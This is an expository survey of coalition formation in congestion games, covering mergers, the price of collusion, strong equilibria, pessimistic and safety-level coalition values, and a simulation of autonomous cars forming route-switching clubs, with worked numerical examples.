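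The example depends on costs that rise steeply at first and then level off. The first extra car adds 12 to each user's cost, the next adds 4 and the last adds 2. If each extra user adds at least as much as the one before, and every strategy is a single resource open to all players, a pure equilibrium still exists after any merger. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky attribute this result to Hayrapetyan and his co-authors. They prove that one also exists, for any increasing costs, if no coalition has more than two members.

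Their proof begins with an equilibrium of the original game and, where possible, rearranges the players so that partners use different resources. The loads stay the same. Partners on different resources do not slow each other down, so the pair has no congestion of its own to relieve, and the profile is still an equilibrium after the merger. (If one resource has more users than there are coalitions, some partners have to share it, and the proof takes a few more steps.)

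The result for pairs does not extend to games in which a strategy contains several resources. Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky give an example in which three players must each choose two of three identical resources. Each user of a resource bears a cost of 0, 3 or 4 when it has one, two or three users, respectively. Suppose players 1 and 2 merge. In their best plans, both use one resource, and each of the other two resources is used by one of them. Player 3 wants to avoid the resource that both use, while the pair wants her on it, so again there is no pure equilibrium.

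This problem does not arise when every cost function is linear, of the form ax + b. Fotakis and colleagues showed that the game among coalitions then has an exact potential, and therefore a pure equilibrium, however many resources a strategy contains.

Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky show that in singleton games linearity is also necessary for an exact potential when at least one coalition is a pair and at least one player is alone. Let a1, a2 and a3 be each user's cost on resource A when it has one, two or three users, and let b1 and b2 be each user's cost on B when it has one or two. The pair starts on A and the third player on B, and four moves lead back to this arrangement.

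| Move | Change in the mover's cost |
|---|---|
| The third player moves to A | a3 − b1 |
| The pair moves one member to B | a2 + b1 − 2·a3 |
| The third player returns to B | b2 − a2 |
| The pair brings its member back to A | 2·a2 − a1 − b2 |

A potential would have to return to its starting value, so the four changes must add up to zero. The costs of B cancel, which leaves 2·a2 = a1 + a3. This means the third user must add exactly as much to the cost as the second did. When costs curve even slightly, there is no exact potential. A game of pairs and single players still has a pure equilibrium, but we can no longer use Rosenthal's argument to show that players who keep making improving moves will reach it.

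### Coalitions that raise the total cost

A coalition considers the congestion its members cause each other but has no reason to care about the congestion it causes to others, so its deviation need not bring the outcome closer to the best one for everybody. Suppose a trip takes 10 minutes for each car on the road if the driver uses road A, and 7 minutes for each car if she uses road B. Driver 1 can only use A, drivers 3 and 4 can only use B, and driver 2 can use either. Acting alone, driver 2 takes A, where her trip lasts 20 minutes, since it would last 21 on B. The four drivers' total travel time is then 68 minutes, with 40 on A and 28 on B.

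If drivers 1 and 2 merge, they send driver 2 to B. This cuts their summed time by 9 minutes, from 40 to 10 + 21 = 31. Drivers 3 and 4 now spend 21 minutes each instead of 14, which adds 14 minutes to their summed time, and the total for all four drivers rises to 73 minutes.

The price of collusion measures this effect as the total cost of the worst equilibrium after coalitions form, divided by the total cost at equilibrium without them. In the example it is 73/68, or about 1.07. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang credit the idea to Hayrapetyan and his co-authors. In *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, they study it for a continuum of drivers, where each coalition can split its traffic over several routes. In that setting all equilibria without coalitions have the same total cost, so the denominator is a single number. In an atomic game with several equilibria, we also have to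 specify which equilibrium the coalitions replace.

Bhaskar and colleagues prove that the price of collusion is 1 when all traffic has the same origin and destination, the network is series-parallel, and delays are smooth, convex and never fall as load increases. A series-parallel network is built by joining roads end to end or side by side. Under these conditions, no set of coalitions can make the total worse, so the known bounds on the price of anarchy, including 4/3 for affine delays, still apply after coalitions form. When drivers have different origins and destinations, the price of collusion can exceed 1 even with linear delays. The drivers in the example with roads A and B also differ, since they do not all have the same choice of roads.

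Wan (2012), in *Coalitions in nonatomic network congestion games*, reaches a stronger conclusion for parallel roads between two points. If costs are smooth, convex and strictly increasing, forming coalitions benefits everyone, and the drivers who stay independent benefit most. Members of a larger coalition have a higher average cost than members of a smaller one.

Suppose 16,000 drivers choose between two roads. Road A takes 2 minutes for every thousand cars on it, and road B takes 16 minutes plus 2 for every thousand. Without coalitions, 12,000 drivers use A, 4,000 use B, and every trip takes 24 minutes. Now suppose 12,000 of the drivers follow a coordinator who minimises their total time. She sends 7,000 to A and 5,000 to B, while the 4,000 independent drivers all take A. Trips now take 22 minutes on A and 26 on B. The independent drivers save 2 minutes each, and the coalition's average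 falls to about 23 minutes 40 seconds. A coalition of 8,000 or fewer would not change the traffic on either road, because independent drivers would switch to A to replace any drivers it moved to B.

In both this example and the highway example, the coalition moves traffic off the faster road and outsiders benefit. Drivers 1 and 2 had an advantage to lose because they started in the equilibrium that put driver 3 on the slow road, whereas in Wan's model everyone has the same travel time before the coalition forms. Wan's equilibrium is also unique before and after coalitions form, so the comparison does not depend on which equilibrium we choose.

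### Outsiders who regroup

In the highway example, driver 3 gains from a merger she takes no part in. If all three drivers act alone, her trip takes 20 or 25 minutes, depending on the equilibrium. If the other two merge, it always takes 20 minutes. A coalition's payoff, even that of a single player, can therefore depend on how the other players are grouped. Games with this property are called partition-form games.

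Sultana and Kavitha analyse atomic congestion games in this way. In each coalition a controller assigns a link to every member, and the coalitions then play a congestion game against each other. The worth of a coalition is the summed reward of its members in a given partition and a given equilibrium, less any cost of coordinating, which we can set to zero for now. If a coalition C places n_C members on a link that has n users in all, and the link pays each user μ(n), then

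worth of C = sum over the links that C uses of [ n_C × μ(n) ]

A new coalition may break up existing ones, and the players left behind may regroup, perhaps in retaliation. If two of five players form a pair, the other three can divide in five ways, and each of the five resulting games may have several equilibria. To know its worth, the pair would have to predict both how the others will group and which equilibrium will follow.

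Sultana and Kavitha assume that a coalition's members can share their total reward, which they can do without money by taking turns on their links. Each player sends a job in every time slot, so two players whose links give rewards of 10 and 8 can alternate and average 9 each. Taking turns always allows an equal split, but it cannot produce every ratio of division, although Sultana and Kavitha say it can. With these two links, neither player can average more than 10 or less than 8, so a more unequal split would require a side payment.

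### Outsiders who are not there

Another way to value a coalition is to calculate what its members would get if nobody else were using the resources. Amar compares this "isolation" rule with the rule that holds outsiders' choices fixed, using an example with two travellers and two routes. Each traveller's cost on the first route is 4 if she is alone on it and 8 if they share it. On the second, it is 5 alone and 7 shared.

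If traveller 1 takes the first route and traveller 2 the second, their costs are 4 and 5, the lowest possible total. Neither gains by switching alone, since traveller 1's cost would rise to 7 and traveller 2's to 8. The arrangement is therefore stable when outsiders are held fixed, even if the two can compensate each other. Under isolation, each traveller could have the first route to herself at a cost of 4. No division of the joint cost of 9 gives both travellers a share of 4 or less, so one of them always appears to do better by leaving.

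When costs never fall with load, adding users can only add congestion, so a group's cost in isolation is at least the sum of its members' individual costs in isolation. Amar proves that a stable division of the joint cost then exists only if the two amounts are equal for the group of all players, as they are when the travellers' best routes do not overlap. If the joint cost is higher, someone appears to do better by leaving, however the cost is divided. But isolation is a poor model of leaving a coalition on a congested road, because a driver who leaves an agreement still shares the road with the other drivers.

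### Three links and three players

Suppose three players each choose one of three links, with the rewards below. If all three chose the same link, each would get less than if only two players shared it.

| | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to a lone user | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Reward to each of two users | 4 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

Sultana and Kavitha call congestion severe when a player does worse sharing even the best link than using the worst link alone. They prove that, under severe congestion with as many links as players, the equilibria are exactly the assignments that put every player on a different link.

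To see why, let players 1 and 2 form a coalition against player 3. If two or more players share a link, another link is empty. One of them could move there and get at least 6 instead of at most 4, and if she has a partner in the coalition, her move does not hurt him. So no profile with a shared link is an equilibrium. If all three are on different links, player 3 would get at most 4 by joining an occupied link. The pair already has the other two links, and any other choice would put at least one of its members on a shared link. If player 3 is on link 1, for example, the pair gets 8 + 6 = 14, and moving its member from link 3 to link 1 would reduce this to 8 + 4 = 12.

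There are six such assignments, two for each link that player 3 might have.

| Player 3's link | Player 3's reward | The pair's links | The pair's worth | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link 3 | 6 | 1 and 2 | 18 | 24 |
| Link 2 | 8 | 1 and 3 | 16 | 24 |
| Link 1 | 10 | 2 and 3 | 14 | 24 |

Under the isolation rule, the pair would be worth 18, as if player 3 always took the worst link. If player 3 stays put, the pair cannot improve on any of the six assignments, even by sharing its rewards. If everyone settles into a new equilibrium after the pair forms, the pair may be worth 18, 16 or 14, so a pair that expects the worst can count on only 14. The same six assignments are equilibria whether the players act alone, as a pair against one, or all together, although a coalition of all three would be indifferent among them. The pair's worth is therefore uncertain only because it is not known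 which equilibrium will follow.

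## Do some equilibria survive every joint deviation, and does that settle which one is played?

When a game has several pure equilibria, we can try to narrow them down by discarding those that some coalition would leave. The ones that remain are called strong equilibria. Some equilibria pass this test, but it seldom settles which one the players will reach, since in many games every equilibrium passes and in others none does. The test also assumes that players outside the coalition never react to its deviation.

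### A pair that leaves the costly equilibrium

The joint-deviation test works well in the three-player game with totals of 6 and 15. In the equilibrium with total 15, all three players take their long options, and none gains by switching alone. But players 1 and 2 could switch to their short options together.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on long options | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
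| Players 1 and 2 switch | 4 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Player 3 follows | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |

After the pair's move, player 1 shares both of her resources with player 3, so her cost is 2 + 2. Player 2 has h2 to herself and shares g2 with player 3, so her cost is 1 + 2. Player 3's cost is 6, which she can reduce to 2 by switching to her short option. The pair gains even before player 3 switches and gains more afterwards, so players 1 and 2 do not need to predict her response.

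The equilibrium with a total cost of 6 is strong. Every strategy in this game contains at least two resources, and each resource adds at least 1 to the cost of every player who uses it, so no player can have a cost below 2. No coalition can improve on that, even if its members can compensate each other.

The test also selects the better equilibrium in the private-cost game, where both players prefer the equilibrium with a total of 2 to the one with a total of 6. In the version with a bridge, the lowest-potential rule picked the equilibrium in which each player has a cost of 5. That equilibrium is not strong, because each player would have a cost of 3 if they switched together.

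### Games where every equilibrium passes

In a singleton game whose costs never fall as load rises, every pure equilibrium is strong. Ron Holzman and Nissan Law-Yone observed this in 1997, and Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz build on it in *Strong and Correlated Strong Equilibria in Monotone Congestion Games*. To see why, suppose a coalition leaves an equilibrium and all its members gain.

- If some resource ends up with more users than before, at least one member has moved there. She would have paid no more if she had moved there alone, so she already had a reason to switch, which is impossible in an equilibrium.
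- If no resource gains users, none loses any either, because each player uses exactly one. The total cost is then the same as before, and so is each outsider's cost. The members' summed cost has not changed, so they cannot all have gained.

Both totals, 3 and 4, therefore survive the test in the two-road game with ties. All six equilibria in the three-link game also survive, so the test does not settle what the pair in that game is worth.

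The argument works only if all users of a resource bear the same cost. In Milchtaich's example, player 1 likes resource 1 best and player 2 likes resource 2 best, if neither has to share. When each is on the other's favourite, neither gains by switching alone, but both gain by swapping places. Hoefer and Skopalik, in *On the Complexity of Pareto-optimal Nash and Strong Equilibria*, show that in singleton games of this kind, where costs again never fall with load, a single joint move that changes the players' places but not the loads can turn any equilibrium into a strong one.

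For road networks, Holzman and Monderer (2014), in *Strong equilibrium in network congestion games*, identify exactly which layouts guarantee a strong equilibrium when costs never fall with load. These are the extension-parallel networks, which we build by joining smaller networks side by side or by adding a single road before or after one. If drivers may use any route between their own start and destination, every Nash equilibrium on such a network is strong. So when the layout alone guarantees that a strong equilibrium exists, the test does not narrow anything down. (The private-cost game escapes this because each player has resources that the other may not use.)

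Requiring equilibria to survive joint deviations can rule out more of them when sharing lowers costs. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz give the example of two players who each choose between facilities costing 2 and 1, with users splitting the cost equally. If both use the more expensive facility, each pays 1 and would still pay 1 after moving alone to the cheaper one. If they move together, each pays 0.5. Singleton games of this type always have a strong equilibrium, but some Nash equilibria are not strong.

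### Games where none passes

Suppose two drivers make a trip with a morning half and an afternoon half, and in each half they choose between road A and a highway. As before, A takes 10 minutes if one driver uses it and 20 if both do, while the highway always takes 25. A is therefore faster in each half, whatever the other driver does. In the only equilibrium, both drivers take A in both halves, and each spends 40 minutes.

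They could do better by taking turns. If driver 1 takes the highway in the morning and driver 2 takes it in the afternoon, each spends 25 + 10 = 35 minutes. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore not strong, so the game has no strong equilibrium. Taking turns is not stable either, because a driver who returned to A for her highway half would cut her trip to 30 minutes.

If the drivers chose only once, the equilibrium would be strong, because whoever took the highway would lose 5 minutes. The second choice lets them compensate each other for that loss. Holzman and Law-Yone found the general pattern behind such failures: two resources x and y, with one strategy that contains both, one that contains only x of the two, and one that contains only y. In the example, x could be road A in the morning and y road A in the afternoon. If the available strategies never form this pattern, a strong equilibrium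 exists for all cost functions that never fall with load. If they do, one can choose such cost functions, and who may use which strategy, so that the game has no strong equilibrium. The game with totals of 6 and 15 also contains the pattern, so its strong equilibrium depends on its particular costs.

A coalition can also randomise jointly. If two drivers choose between A and the highway only once, and toss a coin to decide who takes the highway, each expects to spend 17.5 minutes instead of 20. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz show that even when costs never fall with load and each strategy is a single resource, any number of players and strategies, with at least two of each, admits cost functions and access rules for which no outcome resists such coalitions.

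Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, propose looking for the least unstable outcome instead. They choose the outcome that minimizes the largest average gain per member that any coalition can get by deviating. Such an outcome always exists if a mediator may draw the players' strategies at random. In the example with two halves, a mediator can toss a coin between keeping both drivers on A and having them take turns on the highway. If the drivers must decide whether to deviate before the toss, a single driver can gain 2.5 minutes on average, and so can each member of the pair. No other arrangement brings the largest gain below 2.5 minutes. This measures how strongly players are tempted to deviate, but a coalition still has a reason to do so.

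### Moves that help one member and harm none

Caskurlu and colleagues also count weakly improving moves, which makes their test stricter than Aumann's. In the two-road game with ties, their test removes the equilibrium with a total of 4, because either driver can move from A to B without lengthening her own trip and save the other a minute.

The stricter test can easily rule out every equilibrium. Caskurlu and colleagues give an example with two identical resources, in which player 1 can use only the first, player 2 only the second, and player 3 either. Suppose each resource takes one minute per user. If player 3 shares the first resource with player 1, both spend 2 minutes. If she moves to the second, she still spends 2 minutes, but player 1's time falls to 1. She now shares with player 2, whose time would fall in the same way if she moved back. Both arrangements are strong in Aumann's sense,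 but neither passes the stricter test.

One solution is partition equilibrium, in which only the coalitions in a given partition can deviate jointly. If players 1 and 3 are partners and player 2 is alone, the arrangement that puts player 3 with player 2 survives. If players 2 and 3 are partners, the other arrangement survives. The partition therefore determines who has to share, and Caskurlu and colleagues take it as given.

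They prove that when all resources have the same increasing cost function, every partition of the players into coalitions has an outcome that resists moves by single players, by those coalitions and by the grand coalition, including moves that help only one member. This holds even if players have access to different resources. To find such an outcome, they take the profiles with the most even loads and, among these, choose one in which no coalition's members could be spread more evenly without making another coalition's spread less even. But they also show that a coalition's improving move can make its members' spread less even by their measure, so the proof does not establish that players who keep making such moves will reach the outcome. Such an outcome may not exist when resources have different cost functions, and three different convex functions are enough for a counterexample.

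### Choosing who can talk to whom

When ten drivers choose between two identical roads, all 252 equilibria are strong and each driver's cost is the same in all of them, but the drivers still have to reach one of them. If each picks a road independently and at random, they split evenly, and so reach an equilibrium, in only 252 of 1,024 cases, or about a quarter of the time. If they talk in pairs and each pair agrees to put one car on each road, they always split evenly.

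Lee and colleagues generalise this to any number of identical resources whose cost rises with load, with each extra user adding at least as much as the one before. They assume that a player who knows nothing about how another coalition has assigned its members to the resources treats all the symmetric possibilities as equally likely. Members keep only agreements of the kind described earlier, which must give them all the same expected cost. Agreements within the coalitions then guarantee the lowest total cost exactly when the partition is "balanced", meaning that every coalition's size is a multiple of the number of resources, m, except that one coalition may have fewer than m members.

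When eleven drivers choose between two roads, five pairs and a lone driver form a balanced partition, and the split is always six and five. The pairs put five cars on each road, so the lone driver is always on the busier one. If all eleven talk together, they reach no agreement, since the six would envy the five. Too little communication is also a problem. If ten drivers form four pairs and two remain alone, those two choose the same road half the time, which makes the split six and four.

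The result depends heavily on symmetry. If two drivers know that one road is 10 per cent slower at every load, they should still take different roads, but the driver on the slower road would envy the other, and they may never agree on who takes which. Lee and colleagues can extend the result to unequal resources only if players do not know which resource is which.

### Checking every coalition

To check whether a profile is a Nash equilibrium, we need only compare each driver's route with her best alternative. A strong equilibrium must also withstand every group of drivers switching to any combination of routes. Hoefer and Skopalik prove that it is co-NP-hard to decide whether a given profile is strong, or whether a game has a strong equilibrium, so no known method settles every case in reasonable time. Both results hold even with two drivers who have the same start and destination.

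The proof uses a longer version of the trip with two choices. The drivers pass through a series of stages, each with a road that is faster for a lone driver and a slower alternative. A driver who takes the slower road loses some minutes, and the other driver saves the same number. In the last stage, one of them has to take the slower road and lose many minutes. Both can gain only if the other driver makes up for this in the earlier stages, where the minutes he loses to detours, minus any she loses to her own, must equal exactly the right number. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a list can be combined to give a particular sum is a well-known hard problem.

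Nash equilibria are easy to find in these same games, but when drivers have different starts and destinations, finding even a pure Nash equilibrium can be hard. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibrium in Network Congestion and Coordination Games* credits Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar with proving that this problem is as hard as any in a large class of searches for a local optimum.

Limiting the size of coalitions does not remove the difficulty. *Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (2024) cites work on equilibria that resist groups of up to k players, but Hoefer and Skopalik's hardness result holds for every k ≥ 2. Singleton games remain easy, even when players value the resources differently. For these games, Hoefer and Skopalik compute an ordinary Nash equilibrium and then reassign players among the same places to minimize total cost, allowing only moves that benefit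 the player who moves.

### Autonomous cars that form a club

The traffic simulation by Psarou and colleagues shows what can happen when outsiders do react. The starting equilibrium, with all fifteen vehicles on the shorter route, also has the lowest total travel time. Once at least two vehicles on the longer route trigger the adaptive light, the shorter route's green phase shrinks from 21 to 9 seconds of each 50-second cycle.

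Psarou and colleagues simulated all 1,024 combinations of route choices for the ten autonomous cars. They imagine that one car, or a fleet operator such as Waymo, runs these simulations overnight, finds a group that would gain by switching together, which they call a club, and invites its members to join. Cars 1 and 5 can form a club because two cars are enough to change the light. The paper lists this pair as the only club found, although the trio of cars 1, 5 and 6 also meets the paper's definition. The table shows travel times in seconds as the club grows from that trio.

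| Vehicles on the longer route | Car 0 | Car 1 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 | Mean of the ten autonomous cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 58 | 59 | 59 | 51 | 48.3 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 77 | 52 | 52 | 57 | 59 | 56.6 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7 | 77 | 52 | 53 | 57 | 52 | 55.8 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6, 7 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 57 | 71 | 55.1 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 57 | 60 | 54.4 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6 and human driver 13 | 54 | 57 | 52 | 56 | 60 | 59.9 |

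When the trio switches, the mean for the autonomous cars rises by 17 per cent. Psarou and colleagues put the increase for all vehicles at about 30 per cent and describe the human drivers as only slightly worse affected than the autonomous cars. This is hard to reconcile with the table, but in either case the switch slows traffic overall.

Cars 0 and 7 would now each gain by switching to the longer route as well. If both do, car 7 is better off going back, which leaves cars 0, 1, 5 and 6 on the longer route. Human driver 13 then gains by joining them, and after that no autonomous car can gain by switching alone. Car 0 ends up with twice its original travel time even though it also switched, and car 1's trip is only a second shorter than at the start.

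The simulation shows that such clubs are possible, but not how common they would be. Psarou and colleagues found 244 combinations of signal timings, thresholds and numbers of human drivers in which the starting equilibrium was not strong, so the effect does not depend on one setting. All 244, however, use the same two-route network and a light that changes abruptly at a threshold. The organiser also has to know every car's travel time in every combination of choices, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra car. On a real road network, an operator would have to search for clubs without checking every possibility.

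Even in this small network, the end state depends on which cars are invited. If cars 1 and 5 invite car 6, the autonomous cars on the longer route end up being 0, 1, 5 and 6. If they invite cars 0 and 4 instead, they end up being 0, 1, 4 and 5. Psarou and colleagues identify these two states as the only strong equilibria among the 1,024 combinations, with the human drivers held on the shorter route. They did not repeat the search for clubs after driver 13 joined, so they do not claim that the final state is strong. Requiring an equilibrium to be strong rules out the starting one, which had the lowest total travel time, but leaves two that differ in whether car 4 or car 6 takes the longer route.

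## What can a coalition count on if it expects the worst equilibrium?

In the three-link game, two players who form a coalition get a total of 18, 16 or 14, depending on which equilibrium follows. Even if they cannot predict the equilibrium, they can calculate their total in the worst one. Sultana and Kavitha use this worst case to test whether a coalition will form.

### The lowest worth over partitions and equilibria

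The pessimistic value of a coalition C is the lowest worth it can have over all partitions that contain it and all their equilibria:

pessimistic value of C = min over partitions containing C of [ min over equilibria of that partition of (worth of C) ]

A new coalition blocks an arrangement if its members' current rewards add up to less than its worst-case value. It could then give every member strictly more, however the outsiders regroup and whichever equilibrium follows. Sultana and Kavitha adapt this rule from earlier work on partition-form games by also taking the minimum over equilibria.

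The two minimisations deal with different risks. In the three-link game, the only partition that contains the pair of players 1 and 2 leaves player 3 alone, so only the equilibrium is in doubt. In the earlier example with four drivers, only the partition is in doubt. If drivers 3 and 4 form a coalition, they spend 28 minutes in total when drivers 1 and 2 act separately, and 42 when those two merge and send driver 2 onto road B. Each partition has one equilibrium, but drivers 3 and 4 can count on nothing better than 42 minutes. (With costs instead of rewards, the worst case is the highest cost.)

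The definition also requires an equilibrium to exist. In Kuniavsky and Smorodinsky's example where three of four drivers merge, the game has no pure equilibrium. No other partition contains that coalition, so the coalition has no pessimistic value. Sultana and Kavitha avoid this problem by considering only games in which every partition has a pure equilibrium.

### Outsiders who hurt themselves

An older worst-case measure drops the requirement that outsiders act in their own interest. Bachrach, Polukarov and Jennings, in *The Good, The Bad and The Cautious*, apply it to congestion games. The coalition chooses its strategies first, and the outsiders then do whatever hurts it most. Its safety level is the most it can secure in this way:

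safety level of C = max over C's choices of [ min over outsiders' choices of (reward of C) ]

In the three-link game, a user alone on link 1, 2 or 3 gets 10, 8 or 6, respectively, and two users sharing a link get 4, 3.2 or 2.4 each. The table shows the coalition's total reward for each of its choices and each reply by player 3.

| The pair's links | Player 3 on link 1 | Player 3 on link 2 | Player 3 on link 3 | Lowest |
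|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 + 8 = 12 | 10 + 3.2 = 13.2 | 10 + 8 = 18 | 12 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 + 6 = 10 | 10 + 6 = 16 | 10 + 2.4 = 12.4 | 10 |
| 2 and 3 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 3.2 + 6 = 9.2 | 8 + 2.4 = 10.4 | 9.2 |

The pair's safety level is 12, which it secures by taking links 1 and 2. If both members use the same link, they get at most 8 in total. To hold the pair to 12, player 3 has to join link 1 and get 4, which she would not do in an equilibrium because she could get 6 on the empty link 3. In the pair's worst equilibrium, player 3 has link 1 to herself and the pair has links 2 and 3, so the pair's pessimistic value is 8 + 6 = 14.

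The pair can do slightly better by randomising. If it takes links 1 and 2 with probability 0.8 and links 2 and 3 with probability 0.2, and player 3 does not see the draw, the pair's expected payoff is at least 12.4. It cannot guarantee more, because player 3 can hold it to 12.4 by choosing link 1 with probability 2/3 and link 2 otherwise.

The order of moves matters too. If player 3 had to choose first, the pair could adapt, and her most harmful choice would be link 1, which leaves the pair with 14. Robert Aumann introduced both versions. *A Generalised λ-Core Concept* (2024) follows the usual naming, in which the coalition moves first for the α value and the outsiders move first for the β value. Atay and Trudeau (2024), in *Optimistic and pessimistic approaches for cooperative games*, describe the reverse order. Martins-da-Rocha and Yannelis (2025), in *Non-emptiness of the alpha-core*,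 explain that the α version makes blocking difficult because one plan must benefit every member against every possible reaction, so many arrangements survive. A coalition that can adapt its plan to the outsiders' choices blocks more easily, and in some games no arrangement survives.

A coalition's safety level is never above its pessimistic value. In any equilibrium, the coalition plays a best reply to the outsiders' strategies, so it gets at least what it could secure against their most harmful strategies.

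The two values can also be equal. Bachrach and colleagues give an example in which resource b pays each user 1 with up to four users and nothing with five, while resource a always pays a small amount, say 0.1. A coalition of three facing one outsider can safely put everyone on b and get 3. With two outsiders, all five players could end up on b and get nothing, so the coalition moves one member to a and secures 2.1. Its pessimistic value is also 2.1, because in one equilibrium a coalition member uses a while both outsiders use b, which limits the coalition to 2.1 without hurting the outsiders.

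### Severe congestion

In its general form, Sultana and Kavitha's theorem on severe congestion covers N players and at least N links. Rank the links by what they pay a lone user, and assume that this ranking stays the same when links have more users and that each link pays less per user as it gets busier. If two players sharing the best link each get less than a lone user of the Nth best, the equilibria are exactly the assignments that put one player on each of the N best links, whatever the partition. (If there are more than N links, the Nth best must be strictly better than the next one, because otherwise a player could use either.)

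First, no two players share a link in an equilibrium. If they did, one of the N best links would be empty, as in the three-link game, and a player who moved there from the shared link would gain without hurting her coalition partners.

Second, nobody uses a link outside the N best. If all players are on different links and one of them is outside the N best, then one of the N best is empty, and her coalition would gain by moving her there.

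Third, every assignment of one player to each of the N best links is an equilibrium. In any such equilibrium, the players outside a coalition of k players occupy N − k of these links, which leaves k for the coalition. The coalition does best by putting one member on each of those k links. If it chose differently, any members alone on their links could not do better as a group than by using the best free links, and any member on a shared link would get less than a lone user gets on the worst of the N best links.

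The set of equilibria is the same for every partition, so the outsiders' grouping has no effect on what a coalition can expect. In its worst equilibrium, the outsiders hold the N − k best links and the coalition has the k worst of the N:

pessimistic value of a coalition of size k = the sum of what the k worst of the N best links pay a lone user

In the three-link game, this is 6 for one player, 6 + 8 = 14 for two and 24 for all three.

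### Every partition is stable

Sultana and Kavitha call a partition stable if, for some equilibrium and some division of each coalition's reward among its members, no new coalition blocks it. Under severe congestion, every partition is stable as long as coordination is free.

Suppose each existing coalition splits its reward equally by rotating its members through its links. In every time slot, all N players are on different links. Any k players considering a new coalition are therefore already on k different links out of the N best, and together they get at least the total reward of the k worst of those N links. Forming the coalition would guarantee them only that total, so they do not block.

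The table shows this for the three-link game. A single player would block only if its present reward were below 6, two players only if their present rewards summed to less than 14, and all three only if theirs summed to less than 24.

| Partition and links | Rewards with equal division | Lowest reward | Lowest sum for two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players alone | 10, 8, 6 | 6 | 14 |
| A pair on links 1 and 2, one player on 3 | 9, 9, 6 | 6 | 15 |
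| A pair on links 1 and 3, one player on 2 | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 16 |
| A pair on links 2 and 3, one player on 1 | 7, 7, 10 | 7 | 14 |
| All three together | 8, 8, 8 | 8 | 16 |

The rewards always add up to 24, so the grand coalition never blocks either.

Some divisions of the rewards can be blocked even in a stable partition. If all three players cooperate and use side payments to split the 24 as 14, 5 and 5, either of the players with 5 can leave and be sure of 6. But Sultana and Kavitha show that if some division of the rewards in a given partition and equilibrium is unblocked, the equal division is too, so we need to test only the equal division. This is because the players are interchangeable, so a new coalition could recruit the members of each existing coalition who receive the least, and an unequal division only makes them easier to attract.

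The constant total also means that the pair's worst equilibrium, where it gets 14, is player 3's best, where she gets 10. In her worst equilibrium, she gets 6 and the pair gets 18. If both sides plan for their worst case, they expect a total of 14 + 6 = 20, although they will share 24, because the two worst cases cannot happen together.

In other games, players' interests are more closely aligned. In the two-player game with private costs, each player's cost is 3 in the worse equilibrium and 1 in the better one. A player who expects the worse equilibrium therefore expects the other player to do badly too.

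### Is this too cautious?

Under severe congestion, a pessimistic coalition acts as if the outsiders always got the equilibrium they wanted. Suppose all three players act alone, and the two on links 2 and 3 consider forming a pair. They now get 14 in total, and as a pair they would get 14, 16 or 18. They do not block, because they cannot be sure of getting more than 14. Real players seem unlikely to always pass up a possible gain with no risk of loss when coordination is free.

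Critics of worst-case reasoning usually object to threats that outsiders would have no reason to carry out. Atay and Trudeau illustrate this with three people who share a production facility. The first unit costs nothing to make, the second costs 1, the third 2 and so on. Person 1 values one unit at 6 and a second at 3. The other two could order six units before her, so that her first unit would cost at least 6 and she would gain nothing. But their own joint gain is highest when they order four or five units, which leaves her a gain of 2 or 1. Atay and Trudeau therefore allow outsiders only choices that maximise their joint gain. The outsiders are indifferent between four units and five, so person 1 still can't be sure which they will choose. Her pessimistic value assumes five and is therefore 1.

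*Cooperative Concurrent Games* raises the same objection to requiring that a deviation benefit the coalition against every possible response, and therefore introduces a second definition. In Sultana and Kavitha's version, outsiders must play an equilibrium, which rules out threats like player 3 joining an occupied link, but they need not group in their own interest. In *Coalition Formation in Games with Externalities*, Montero (2021) criticises this part of the pessimistic approach for assuming that outsiders regroup to hurt the coalition "regardless of their own interest". She instead models coalition formation as a bargaining game, so a coalition can predict how outsiders will group. In the example with four drivers, the threat that drivers 1 and 2 will merge is credible because merging saves them 9 minutes.

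Neither criticism affects the pair's value of 14 in the three-link game, because player 3 has no one to regroup with and no reason to leave link 1. The pair might have reasons to think this equilibrium is unlikely, but they don't follow from the definition of an equilibrium. Provided that the players reach an equilibrium, the pessimistic value of 14 is the most the pair can count on, since at least one equilibrium gives it no more than that.

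Worst-case forecasts are sometimes too low to be useful. Atay and Trudeau discuss countries along a river, where those outside a coalition take their water first. A coalition that excludes the country furthest downstream can then count on nothing, because an outsider further downstream may claim all the water that reaches it. They conclude that the most pessimistic bound is not always the most interesting one.

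But pessimism does not always stop coalitions from forming. In the three-player game with totals of 6 and 15, players 1 and 2 have a joint cost of 10 in the costly equilibrium. If they merge, taking their short options is best for them whatever player 3 does, so the resulting partition has only one equilibrium, in which their joint cost is 4. The pair therefore blocks the costly equilibrium even though it expects the worst.

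Bachrach and colleagues give another example, with three players and two identical links. Each link gives 2 to a lone user, or 1 to each user if two or three share it, so the best total is 4. A pair that uses both links gets 3 whichever one the third player joins, so its safety level and its pessimistic value are both 3. No matter how the three players divide the 4, some pair gets at most 8/3 and therefore blocks the division. Every Nash equilibrium of this game is strong, but some pair still blocks each division because here members can compensate each other.

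When pessimism keeps players from breaking away, the group may benefit or suffer. Kóczy discusses a model by Funaki and Yamato in which players share a common resource and may overuse it. They can avoid overuse if they expect the worst from breaking away, but not if they expect the best and there are at least four players.

### How hard are these values to compute?

Under severe congestion, a coalition's value is the sum of the rewards of the k worst links. In general, even a single player's value may be hard to find.

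When all players have the same strategies, a coalition's safety level depends only on its size. Bachrach and colleagues show that, once we know the safety level for each size, it is easy to tell whether a stable division of the grand coalition's reward exists. We test the equal division, and if some coalition blocks it, no division is stable. To test any other division, we rank the players by their shares and, for each k, compare the sum of the k smallest shares with the safety level for size k. This takes N comparisons, although there are 2^N possible coalitions.

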